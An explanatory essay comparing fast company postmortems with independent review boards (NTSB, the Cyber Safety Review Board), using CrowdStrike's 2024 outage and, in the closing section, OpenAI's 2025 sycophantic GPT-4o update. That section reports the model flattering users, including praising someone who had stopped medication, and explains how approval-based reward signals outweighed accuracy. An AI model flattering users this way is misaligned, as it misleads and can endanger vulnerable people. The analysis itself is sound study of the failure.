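# Fast company postmortems of AI and software failures, and whether they can stand in for independent review

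## What a postmortem is and how long independent review takes

In the software industry, a postmortem is a written account of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. Engineers write most postmortems for their own colleagues, but after a serious outage, a security breach or an AI model's public misbehaviour, companies often publish one within days or weeks. For many failures, it remains the fullest explanation anyone outside the company gets. The alternative is independent review, in which people the company does not employ investigate the failure, and the company does not control the scope, evidence or wording.

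Company postmortems come out much faster than independent reviews. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Five days later, CrowdStrike published a preliminary review, which it marked as subject to revision. No public board ever reported on the outage. The United States had a board for serious cyber incidents at the time, but it never took up the case, and the government dismissed all its members six months after the outage.

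### The engineers' document

The best-known description of postmortems is *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It describes a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the steps engineers took to contain it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions meant to stop it from happening again. Writers usually present the incident as a timeline. Google's teams agree beforehand on what calls for a postmortem, so they don't have to argue afterwards about whether an embarrassing incident deserves one. Common triggers are downtime that users notice, any data loss, a slow recovery, a monitoring failure, or an engineer having to step in, for instance with a rollback (withdrawing an update and restoring the earlier version).

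Google also requires postmortems to be blameless. The writers look for causes without accusing any person or team of bad conduct, and they assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This is because engineers who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and a company cannot fix a fault that nobody reports. Google traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The term may come from the online marketplace Etsy. A commenter under The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have coined it in a post on Etsy's engineering blog.

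At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had tested it thoroughly, and he rolled it back immediately. He received two bonuses from his peers and applause from an audience of thousands, including Google's founders.

Before a postmortem circulates at Google, senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause analysis is deep enough and whether the planned repairs have the right priority. Google says an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed". These reviewers are insiders who know the system, while readers of a published postmortem mostly have only the text. No outsider decides in advance which failures require a postmortem.

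Publication also changes the effect of the blameless rule. Inside a company, the rule protects an engineer from the boss. In public, a sentence like "the release process did not catch the fault" also shields whoever decided how much testing the process would include. That decision is an organisational cause, meaning any decision, incentive, staffing choice or habit that let a technical fault arise or go unnoticed. Google's rule encourages writing about such causes, since its aim is to fix systems instead of people. But a company can blame no one and still trace a failure only as far as the code. The fuller report that often follows a preliminary review is usually titled "root cause analysis" and should trace the failure to the conditions that produced it, but the company decides how far back to go.

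A public postmortem also serves more purposes than an internal one. The company must first tell customers whether their systems are safe to run and what they should change. It also has to reassure those customers so that they stay. Engineers elsewhere can learn from the fault and look for it in their own systems. Lawyers will review the text too, because people who lost money may sue. A full account is better for repair and shared learning, but the company often has reason to publish a shorter one to reassure customers and protect itself legally.

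DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues in its brief *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that a company or government investigating itself has financial, legal and reputational motives to soften its findings, or at least the published version. In DFRLab's view, hiring a specialist firm to handle the incident does not remove these motives, because such firms concentrate on recovery, work under time pressure and need to keep their clients happy. This does not make any particular postmortem false, but its omissions are unlikely to be random.

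### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Transport has the most developed alternative. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It handles about 1,200 aviation cases and 60 others a year, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The agency is separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator to which the NTSB often makes recommendations.

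The NTSB publishes facts well before it gives a cause. After a major accident, its team typically spends four to ten days on the scene and tries to brief the press daily, without analysis. The board issues a preliminary report roughly a month after an accident. NTSB's *Media Resources* explains that this report contains only facts collected on the scene, with no finding of cause, and the agency asks journalists not to use it to speculate about one. When the fact-gathering ends, the board opens a public docket with interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other documents. The final report, which includes the probable cause, can take one to two years. For major accidents, the members usually vote at 12 to 18 months, according to NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). The board may issue urgent safety recommendations at any point.

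A software company's preliminary review differs from the NTSB's preliminary report in that the company generally names a cause within days. Some of that speed is justified, because a software fault often leaves logs and engineers can often reproduce it on a test machine, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. But an NTSB team also includes groups for operations, human performance and maintenance records, and questions of that kind would take time to answer at a software company too.

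The agency can require people to give evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators may enter the site, take possession of wreckage and records, copy any relevant document and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They alone decide how and when to test the evidence. An aircraft operator must keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the board releases it from doing so. The maximum civil fine under these rules is only $1,850. Subpoenas have more force because, under the U.S. Code, the board can ask a federal court to enforce them, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

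The board uses these powers without assigning blame, much as Google's rule requires, except that its investigators are outsiders. It does not determine anyone's rights or liability, and it leaves crimes to the police and the FBI. Another provision of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. That provision covers only the board's reports, so a company that publishes its own postmortem has to expect a plaintiff to quote it. That is a fair reason for companies to be cautious, and also a reason for readers to want a second account.

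The manufacturer still takes part. The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine and signalling system, so it uses a party system. It invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident to lend technical specialists for the fact-finding. Only the FAA has a right to take part. For everyone else, participation is "a privilege", according to the NTSB form for parties, which excludes lawyers, litigants and representatives of insurers. Where practicable, a party's representative should not have been directly involved in the accident. The specialists work under the board's direction, and a party that withholds information can lose its place. Only the board analyses the facts and determines the cause.

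A party to an NTSB investigation may review its own procedures after an accident, in effect writing a postmortem, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to tell the investigator-in-charge about the review and hand over the findings. It may not publish what it learns from the investigation without permission. Under the NTSB's guidance, manufacturers may describe their equipment in general terms and state how many units are in service, but they may not characterise how the equipment performed in the accident, suggest that the crew acted wrongly, or insist that their product did no harm. An aircraft maker that published its own explanation on day five, as CrowdStrike did, would risk removal from the investigation. Near the end of the investigation, each party can submit its proposed findings and probable cause. Those submissions go into the public docket, where anyone can compare them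 with the evidence and the board's conclusion.

Dependence on the manufacturer has gone wrong at least once. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, Boeing told the board that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory of a fuel-vapour explosion in the centre tank. It later emerged that the company had not handed over a study of that hazard in military 747s. The board then commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to review its methods. RAND concluded in 2000 that the party system was still a key part of the process, because the parties have knowledge of design and operation that no one else can supply. So even a board that can issue subpoenas relies partly on the company to reveal what information exists, and an investigator without that power relies on it much more.

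### A board for cyber incidents

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). He was responding to the SolarWinds intrusion, an espionage campaign that had reached US government agencies through a supplier's software. The Department of Homeland Security launched the board in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board, recounts its history in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) and calls its likeness to the NTSB loose.

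The CSRB resembled the NTSB only loosely. The NTSB has full-time members and a permanent staff of investigators, while the CSRB's members served part-time and kept their other jobs. A senior Homeland Security official chaired the board, and its recommendations went to the secretary of that department. *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, the official page from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that supported the board, describes it as an advisory body. Several members came from the industry they would be judging. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from the review of Microsoft, a competitor in cloud services. A co-founder of CrowdStrike was also a member, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, and would presumably have had to step aside if the board had reviewed the 2024 outage.

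The board began four reviews and finished three. The dates come from DFRLab and Greene, and the durations are approximate.

| Subject of the review | Began | Reported | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used open-source library | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
| Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into large companies | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
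| The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service | August 2023 | March 2024 | 7 months |
| Salt Typhoon, Chinese intrusions into US telecom companies | By late 2024 | Never | Halted January 2025 |

So independent review of a software failure does not have to take two years. But speed had drawbacks here too. DFRLab reports the concern that the Log4j review came so soon after the flaw was discovered that it was closer to emergency response than to hindsight. More than four months after the board issued its report, the government disclosed that attackers had used Log4j to get into a federal agency. Greene now thinks the board should not open a review while an incident is still under way, partly because the people it needs to interview are busy containing the damage.

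The board also had no power to compel anyone to give evidence. For the Log4j review, members interviewed nearly 80 organisations and individuals, all of whom took part voluntarily. In IT Brew's *IT pros consider immediate consequences of a halted CSRB*, Katie Moussouris, one of the first members, said this willingness was "proving a theory". Microsoft also cooperated with a review that found its security culture inadequate. But the board never reviewed SolarWinds, the intrusion that had prompted its creation, and it is unclear why. The chair said Log4j was a better use of the board's resources at the time. Outside commentators wondered whether the board could have investigated so prominent an attack without subpoenas, or whether officials disliked the prospect of a report on the government's own security.

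Greene favours giving the board a limited power to compel cooperation, subject to approval by officials outside it, and expects that having this power would mean the board rarely needed to use it. He also describes a drawback of outside review that its supporters tend to overlook, which is that companies can say less to both reviewers and emergency responders when the two are too close. During the Salt Typhoon intrusions, telecom companies worried that whatever they told CISA in the emergency would reach the board, and Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent weeks assuring them that it would not.

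On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, in a memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*. The board's Salt Typhoon review stopped before it was finished. Total Telecom's *Senators push Homeland Security to reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that the department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, said the board would return "at the right time", and that four senators pressed for its return in a letter of May 2025. Greene wrote that by September 2025 the administration had appointed nobody to the board, although it had left Biden's order in force.

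There is no sign that the old board has been revived since then. In September 2026 a senator proposed a new board for hacks by AI agents. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) noted that AI companies still largely controlled the investigation and public reporting of such incidents. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers would have little reason to propose a new board if the old one were operating again.

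Even at full strength, the CSRB would have covered only some AI and software failures, because its mandate was "significant cyber incidents", with an emphasis on threats and vulnerabilities. A faulty update with no attacker behind it might have qualified, but a chatbot that flatters its users or posts abuse almost certainly would not have.

For most software and AI failures, then, the company's account comes first and may be the only one ever published. Three questions help in judging such an account. What did people outside the company gain from having it within days, and would they have lost much by waiting? What did it leave out, especially about the decisions behind the technical fault? Who could check it against evidence the company had not selected?

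## CrowdStrike's reviews of the July 2024 outage

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for signs of intrusion. The software installed on each machine, called the sensor, runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault stops the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a small file of new detection patterns, and computers that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

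The rollback protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not fix those that had. Many of those crashed again on restarting, and technicians had to repair some by hand. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres took days to undo the damage, as Landwehr and Westby noted in *Statement on Mass Cybersecurity Incidents Likely to Recur* (2024), written for a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists.

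CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, apologised on television on the day of the outage and said an update had contained a bug. The company published its preliminary review on 24 July and its twelve-page root cause analysis on 6 August. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, so most of the repair work was over before the second report came out. CrowdStrike used that report to explain the failure and to show that it would not happen again.

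### Twenty inputs for 21 fields

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It occasionally releases new versions of the program, which include what it calls Sensor Content and go through a long series of tests. Between versions, it sends out Rapid Response Content, files of patterns that the sensor uses to detect suspicious behaviour. These files help the sensor keep up with attackers, who change their methods faster than a software company can release new versions.

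A pattern file only works with a template that is already built into the sensor. The template defines the fields a pattern can test, and CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the values to look for. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike delivered the patterns for this template in a file numbered 291.

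The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that gathered the data for comparison supplied only 20 inputs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the mismatch went unnoticed for nearly five months. During that time, every pattern that used the template had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing 21st input.

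One of the two patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in field 21. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, a component called the Content Interpreter tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of a piece of text. There was no memory at that address, and Windows halts with a blue screen when code in the kernel tries to read memory that isn't there.

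Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, but the interpreter had no such check.

### Why the tests passed

When CrowdStrike built version 7.11, its tools did not compare the number of fields in the template's definition with the number of inputs in the code. The automated tests ran a fixed set of 12 cases, using data chosen by hand that always had a wildcard in field 21, so they skipped that field. The company's stress test on 5 March also skipped it, because the test used a pattern made to match any possible value.

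CrowdStrike then released four patterns to customers between 5 March and 24 April, and all of them worked. All four had a wildcard in the last field, field 21, so the later releases provided no more evidence about that field than the first had, even though four successes looked like good evidence that the template was sound.

The last check before release was the Content Validator, which compared each new pattern with the template's definition. The definition specified 21 inputs, and the 19 July pattern passed. The validator did not run the pattern through the interpreter. CrowdStrike had tested the template with one pattern at the start but did not repeat the test for each later pattern. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught the problem either, because it covers each version of the sensor with the pattern files that exist at the time, and this file was created months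 after the version it crashed.

After the validator, there were no further checks before the file reached customers. CrowdStrike did not use staged deployment (releasing to a small group first and expanding only if nothing breaks) for pattern files. Any Windows machine with version 7.11 or later that was online during the 78 minutes could receive the file.

### What changed between the two reports

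CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) blamed the pattern file and the tool that had checked it. The company wrote that one of the patterns had passed "despite containing problematic content data" because of "a bug in the Content Validator". It also said that Sensor Content had not triggered the event, and described at length how carefully it tests Sensor Content. CrowdStrike's short executive summary (2024) described the cause simply as a defect in the content that validation had missed. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says Bug In Validation Process Led To Massive Outage* noted that the company had not said what caused the bug in the validator.

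The root cause analysis traces much of the fault to the sensor's own code. The template, which is part of Sensor Content, was defined with an input that the code did not supply, and the pattern used that input. The validator missed the mismatch because it relied on the template's definition. CrowdStrike fixed the code so that it supplied 21 inputs, which the company called "the correct number".

The first review's statement about Sensor Content was narrowly true, since a new pattern file did set off the crash. But a customer who read it on 24 July could reasonably have concluded that the sensor was sound and only the file was faulty. CrowdStrike revised this impression in its second report without saying so, and said instead that it was "going into further depth".

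The dates of the repairs suggest that a lack of time doesn't fully explain what the preliminary review left out. According to the root cause analysis, engineers developed a patch on 19 July, the day of the outage, to make the build tools check the number of inputs a template provides. Someone at CrowdStrike therefore probably knew about the mismatch five days before the preliminary review, which mentions neither the 21 fields nor the 20 inputs. The company may have wanted to be certain before it published, and it clearly marked the review as preliminary. But for 13 days, the public explanation mentioned the validator and omitted the older, underlying fault.

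Only CrowdStrike's first review explains why the company's people thought the release was safe. In it, CrowdStrike wrote that it had released the July patterns because of the testing in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier successful releases. The second report describes the earlier tests and releases as events that failed to expose the fault, and omits the word "trust".

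The second report has six findings, each with one or more repairs.

| Finding | Repair | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| The build tools did not check the number of fields in the template | A check in the build tools | Developed 19 July, in use from 27 July |
| The interpreter did not check the length of the list | A length check, and code that supplies all 21 inputs | Check added 25 July; update for customers due by 9 August |
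| Tests covered too few kinds of pattern | Automated tests that put a specific value in every field | None |
| The Content Validator contained a logic error | A block on anything except a wildcard in field 21, and further checks | Further checks due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new pattern in the interpreter | New test procedures for every pattern | None |
| Patterns "should have staged deployment" | Release in successive rings, and more control for customers | None |

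CrowdStrike's work on the code was quick and specific. A customer with access to a later version of the sensor could check at least some of it, and CrowdStrike said it had examined its other templates on every platform and found no further mismatches. The changes to testing and release are harder to check from outside and, unlike the code work, have no dates.

### Rival explanations

Some early commentators believed the file had been damaged. *Reflections on the Crowdstrike Outage*, a personal blog post, described it as "apparently consisting of all zeros" (null bytes). If that had been right, something would have gone wrong in storing or sending the file, and the number of fields in a template would have had little to do with the outage.

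CrowdStrike's second report contains evidence against the claim that the pattern file held only zeros. It reproduces part of a crash dump, the record of memory that Windows can save when it fails. The dump shows a list of 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st value that does not point to usable memory. It also shows the sensor trying to fetch item 21. By CrowdStrike's account, the pattern file had specified that position, which a file of only zeros could not have done.

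The technical part of CrowdStrike's account deserves a good deal of confidence because outsiders could see where the sensor crashed and what it was trying to read. CrowdStrike chose which crash dump to publish, but it did not control all the others, because the crashed computers and the records on them belonged to its customers. David Weston of Microsoft had already published an analysis of the crash on Microsoft's security blog in late July, and CrowdStrike presented its own as an expansion of that one. For the 12 test cases, the stress test and the discussions before the release, outsiders had only the company's word.

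A more serious challenge came from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, which alleged that attackers could exploit the bug. CrowdStrike published a rebuttal on 7 August without naming anyone, and The Stack, a technology news site, identified Qihoo 360 as its target. An exploitable bug would be worse for customers than one that only crashes machines, because an intruder who can run code in the kernel controls the whole computer.

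In that rebuttal, *Tech Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike argued that even an attacker who controlled the stray value could not use it to write to memory or take over the program, because the sensor only reads the value and compares it with a pattern. The company also argued that an attacker would need to plant a malicious pattern file, but the sensor accepts these files only from CrowdStrike's servers and checks that nobody has altered them. The sensor keeps the files in a folder that only someone with administrator rights can change, and such a person already has most of what the attack would provide.

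Both arguments are plausible and specific enough for another expert to challenge. For confirmation, CrowdStrike relied on two outside software security vendors that it said had examined the claims, but it did not name them or publish what they wrote. It also conceded that the sensor might contain unforeseen vulnerabilities, and invited researchers to report any they found. Readers who could not analyse the driver themselves had to decide which of two security companies to believe, and one of them was defending its own product.

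### Why every customer got the file at once

The sixth finding is the shortest in the root cause analysis. The other five each describe something that had gone wrong. In the sixth, CrowdStrike wrote only that each pattern "should be deployed in a staged rollout", then described the fix without explaining why it had not already been doing this.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to pattern files. A customer that chose to keep an older version of the sensor on its most important machines still received the 19 July file if that version was 7.11 or later.

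Neither CrowdStrike report explains why the file of 19 July had to reach every customer at the same moment. Speed could justify such a release if criminals were already using a new technique, because customers would be unprotected against it until they received the pattern. But according to the preliminary review, CrowdStrike sent this file as part of regular operations, to gather data on "possible novel threat techniques".

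Some of the missing background later appeared in a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). The judge quoted CrowdStrike's annual reports for 2023 and 2024, which advertised that Falcon worked "in real time across [its] entire global customer base". The 2023 report also listed automatic delivery of protection "to every customer" as a key benefit. The judge was deciding what investors could have known, not why the outage happened. Still, the quotations suggest an organisational cause that the postmortem does not mention: CrowdStrike sold its product partly on sending updates to everybody at once, and would have had to give up some of that to stage them.

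Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about how complex systems fail, responded the day after CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis. In Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike* (2024), Hochstein wrote that the report's biggest disappointment was its lack of insight into "how the system got to this point". Hochstein listed questions the company could have answered. Had a pattern file ever caused a crash before? Was anything new about this template? Was it normal to fill in test data this way, and if so, why had it never caused trouble? Had customers asked for staged releases, and how had the company ranked that request against other work? Was any reliability work already planned?

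Hochstein's premise is that people made sensible decisions with the information and constraints they had, so an explanation has to reconstruct both. This is close to Google's blameless rule, and none of Hochstein's questions requires CrowdStrike to name or accuse an employee. Hochstein admitted that it was "too much to hope for" that a public report would go so far. The Stack reported similar criticism from others, who said that CrowdStrike's report was wordy and ignored organisational causes. It also suspected that the marketing department had worked on the report because of the explanation's opening, which praises the sensor's "powerful on-sensor AI and machine learning models" even though the component that crashed was a pattern matcher.

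A few days later, Hochstein offered a possible answer through a thought experiment in Surfing Complexity's *The "CrowdStrike" approach to reliability work* (2024). It rests on three assumptions: no pattern file had ever caused an incident, the company directed its reliability work at the causes of past incidents, and none of the August repairs would have addressed one of those causes. On these assumptions, nobody would have got round to staging pattern files, because no earlier failure had shown a need to. Hochstein did not know whether the assumptions were true. The post is useful mainly because it shows how ordinary the missing explanation might be. It also implies a criticism of the six findings, which explain thoroughly how this failure happened but give little sign of where the next one might start.

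CrowdStrike's two reports also have more obvious gaps when compared with Google's guidance. They omit the number of machines that crashed and any mention of cancelled flights or disrupted hospitals. They don't explain how the company discovered the problem or what its staff did during the 78 minutes. A company with sensors on millions of machines might have been expected to notice within minutes that they were going offline, but readers can't tell from the reports whether it did.

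CrowdStrike never replied to these questions directly. Its closest response was a list of commitments in *One Year Later* (2025), a post for the first anniversary of the outage. By then, the company had a new distribution system that released pattern files in rings. Customers could set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock a machine to a particular version of the content. The sensor could detect that a computer was crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode. CrowdStrike also announced that it would soon appoint a Chief Resilience Officer, who would report to the chief executive.

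These are substantial changes that go well beyond fixing the bug. CrowdStrike wrote that the new system extends the testing principles "used for core software to every content release", an indirect admission that content had not met that standard before. Companies do not usually create a senior role for resilience unless they have found an organisational problem, but CrowdStrike's post does not say what the problem was. On customer control, it says that after the outage the company "understood that customers wanted even more", which does not answer Hochstein's question about earlier requests.

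### Outside reviewers, Congress and the courts

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike promised several independent reviews of its code and independent reviews of its quality process "from development through deployment". By 6 August it had hired two security vendors, which had started by reviewing the code and process behind the July failure. A review of the quality process could have answered the question that the sixth finding leaves unanswered.

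This was an invited investigation, meaning a review by outsiders whom the company admits on terms it set or agreed to. CrowdStrike chose and paid the vendors, and does not name them in its postmortems. In the anniversary post, CrowdStrike said that regular reviews by "outside leading experts" now covered its code, quality processes and operational procedures and had helped it improve, but it reported no findings, even in summary. The reviews therefore give readers almost no help in deciding whether the root cause analysis is complete, though they may well have been rigorous and made the product safer.

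On 11 August 2024, Landwehr and Westby called on behalf of the ACM committee for the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate "promptly, thoroughly, and publicly". They offered the help of ACM's experts, but the board never took up the case. One of their questions was why CrowdStrike had released the file without thorough testing. Most of the others were about matters no single company could have reported on: why some systems escaped, why some organisations recovered faster than others, how best to restart machines by hand, and where international coordination had failed.

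On 24 September 2024 a CrowdStrike executive, Adam Meyers, testified under oath before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to the shareholders who later sued, Meyers confirmed that the company had neither tested such updates in a separate environment before release nor released them in stages, and said that it would now do both. The two reports had already made most of this clear. Meyers also told the subcommittee that "the content update was not code", as both reports had said of pattern files in general.

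CrowdStrike later relied on that distinction in court. The shareholders, led by the head of New York State's pension fund, claimed that the company had misled investors about how well it tested its software. CrowdStrike answered in part that pattern files are not software. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to decide that point so early in the case. An engineer can reasonably call the file configuration data, but it helps to know when reading the postmortems that the same wording became part of a legal defence.

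The complaint contained the kind of information that the postmortems lacked. Citing former employees, the shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and that its executives put "speed over everything else" (Insurance Journal, 2026). They also alleged that employees had warned about these problems and that earlier faulty updates had crashed some systems. They pointed out that Kurtz and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, had been chief technology officers at the security company McAfee in 2010, when McAfee caused a similar outage by releasing a faulty update without a staged rollout.

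No court has decided whether the former employees' allegations about testing are true. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the shareholders' case on 12 January 2026. He held that two of the fifteen disputed statements, both about compliance with federal security requirements, were plausibly misleading, but that the shareholders had not shown enough to infer an intent to deceive, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026). CrowdStrike won on several other statements because it had disclosed that its pattern files went out automatically and in real time, and the judge thought an investor who knew this would hardly expect the files to go through normal testing. The shareholders did not appeal, and in April 2026 a group of them dropped a related suit against the company's directors, according to Bloomberg Law's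 *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026).

Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million, has got further in its dispute with CrowdStrike. On 4 August 2024, two days before CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis, a lawyer for the company wrote to Delta's lawyer about the airline's threat to sue, and CrowdStrike's position was that it owed less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Anyone drafting the sixth finding that week would have known that an admission about staged deployment could be expensive. Outsiders can't tell whether this affected the wording.

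Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike "cut corners, took shortcuts" and bypassed the testing it advertised, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe narrowed the fraud claim but let much of the case proceed. Delta may try to prove gross negligence and computer trespass, the latter on the theory that it had opted out of automatic updates and CrowdStrike installed one anyway. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the judge made no finding about how CrowdStrike tests its updates. CrowdStrike maintains that its contract with Delta limits any damages to single-digit millions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

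In the passage on gross negligence, Ellerbe cited a remark by CrowdStrike's president, Sentonas, as part of the reasoning for letting a $500 million claim proceed. Sentonas had accepted an award for the "Most Epic Fail" at a hacking conference in August 2024 and said it was important to own up when "you do things horribly wrong", an attitude many people in the industry would consider right. The shareholders similarly used the preliminary review as an admission that the company had not done the necessary testing.

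The federal government completed one investigation connected with the outage, in which the Department of Transportation examined why Delta took so much longer than other airlines to recover. It closed the case without penalties in November 2025, and the decision became public in June 2026. According to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, the department explained that Delta's passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage and disabilities. The department made no findings about CrowdStrike's software.

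Little is known about the other open inquiries. CrowdStrike disclosed in *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal notes to its March 2026 annual report, that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked it for information about the outage and about how it records revenue. Airline passengers were appealing the dismissal of their suit. By then, CrowdStrike had recorded about $178 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters over two financial years.

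According to the same notes, Delta's case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Internal messages about testing, staged releases and customers' requests would be relevant to a claim of gross negligence, so Delta's lawyers may already have answers to some of Hochstein's questions. The public will see those answers only if they appear in court filings or at a trial, and a settlement could keep most of them private.

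## OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025

In late April 2025, nine months after the CrowdStrike outage, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise almost anything users wrote. Outsiders had far less to examine than CrowdStrike's customers, who had much of the evidence on their own crashed machines. ChatGPT users could share screenshots of the flattery, but only OpenAI had both versions of the model, the training data and the test results.

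Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Some replies were merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly suggested opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), an investigation for The New York Times. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former senior technology officials at US regulators and the Justice Department, describes a dangerous reply, in which ChatGPT expressed pride in the honesty of a user who wrote of having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

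### Two accounts in three days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives a chatbot before any user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. A shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025).

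The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's April post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one, in a blog entry that shares the longer post's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The two OpenAI posts differ on nearly every point a reader would care about.

| | Post of 29 April | Account of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much focus on "short-term feedback" | Several changes combined, including a new training signal built on users' ratings |
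| Tests before release | Not described | Four kinds of check, with mostly good results |
| Warnings | None mentioned | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Decision to release | Not described | OpenAI put users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, which was "the wrong call" |
| Possible harm | Discomfort and distress | Also anger, impulsive actions, emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health |
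| Remedies | New training techniques, more guardrails, a choice of personalities | Sycophancy tests, power to block a release over behaviour, fuller release notes |

OpenAI also changed its account of the ratings in May. In April, it had listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things it used to teach its models, which made this sound like an established method that had been taken a little too far. Three days later, it disclosed that the update had added a training signal based on those ratings. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be OpenAI's first use of the data for that purpose, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

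### How approval could outweigh accuracy

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from the May account, which describes how OpenAI builds an update. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text. They then train it on good example answers written by people or by existing models. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

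The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. According to OpenAI, the April changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

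This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan whose rent is higher than its expected sales. One answer points out the problem, and another calls the plan inspired. The primary signal scores the critical answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering answer 6. A second signal, which predicts users' approval, scores them 4 and 9.

| Weights (invented) | Critical answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
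|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 | Critical |
| 75% primary, 25% approval | 7.0 | 6.75 | Critical |
| 70% primary, 30% approval | 6.8 | 6.9 | Flattering |

In the last row, the primary signal still scores the critical answer two points higher, but it now has less weight. Training would push the model towards flattery on every prompt with scores like these.

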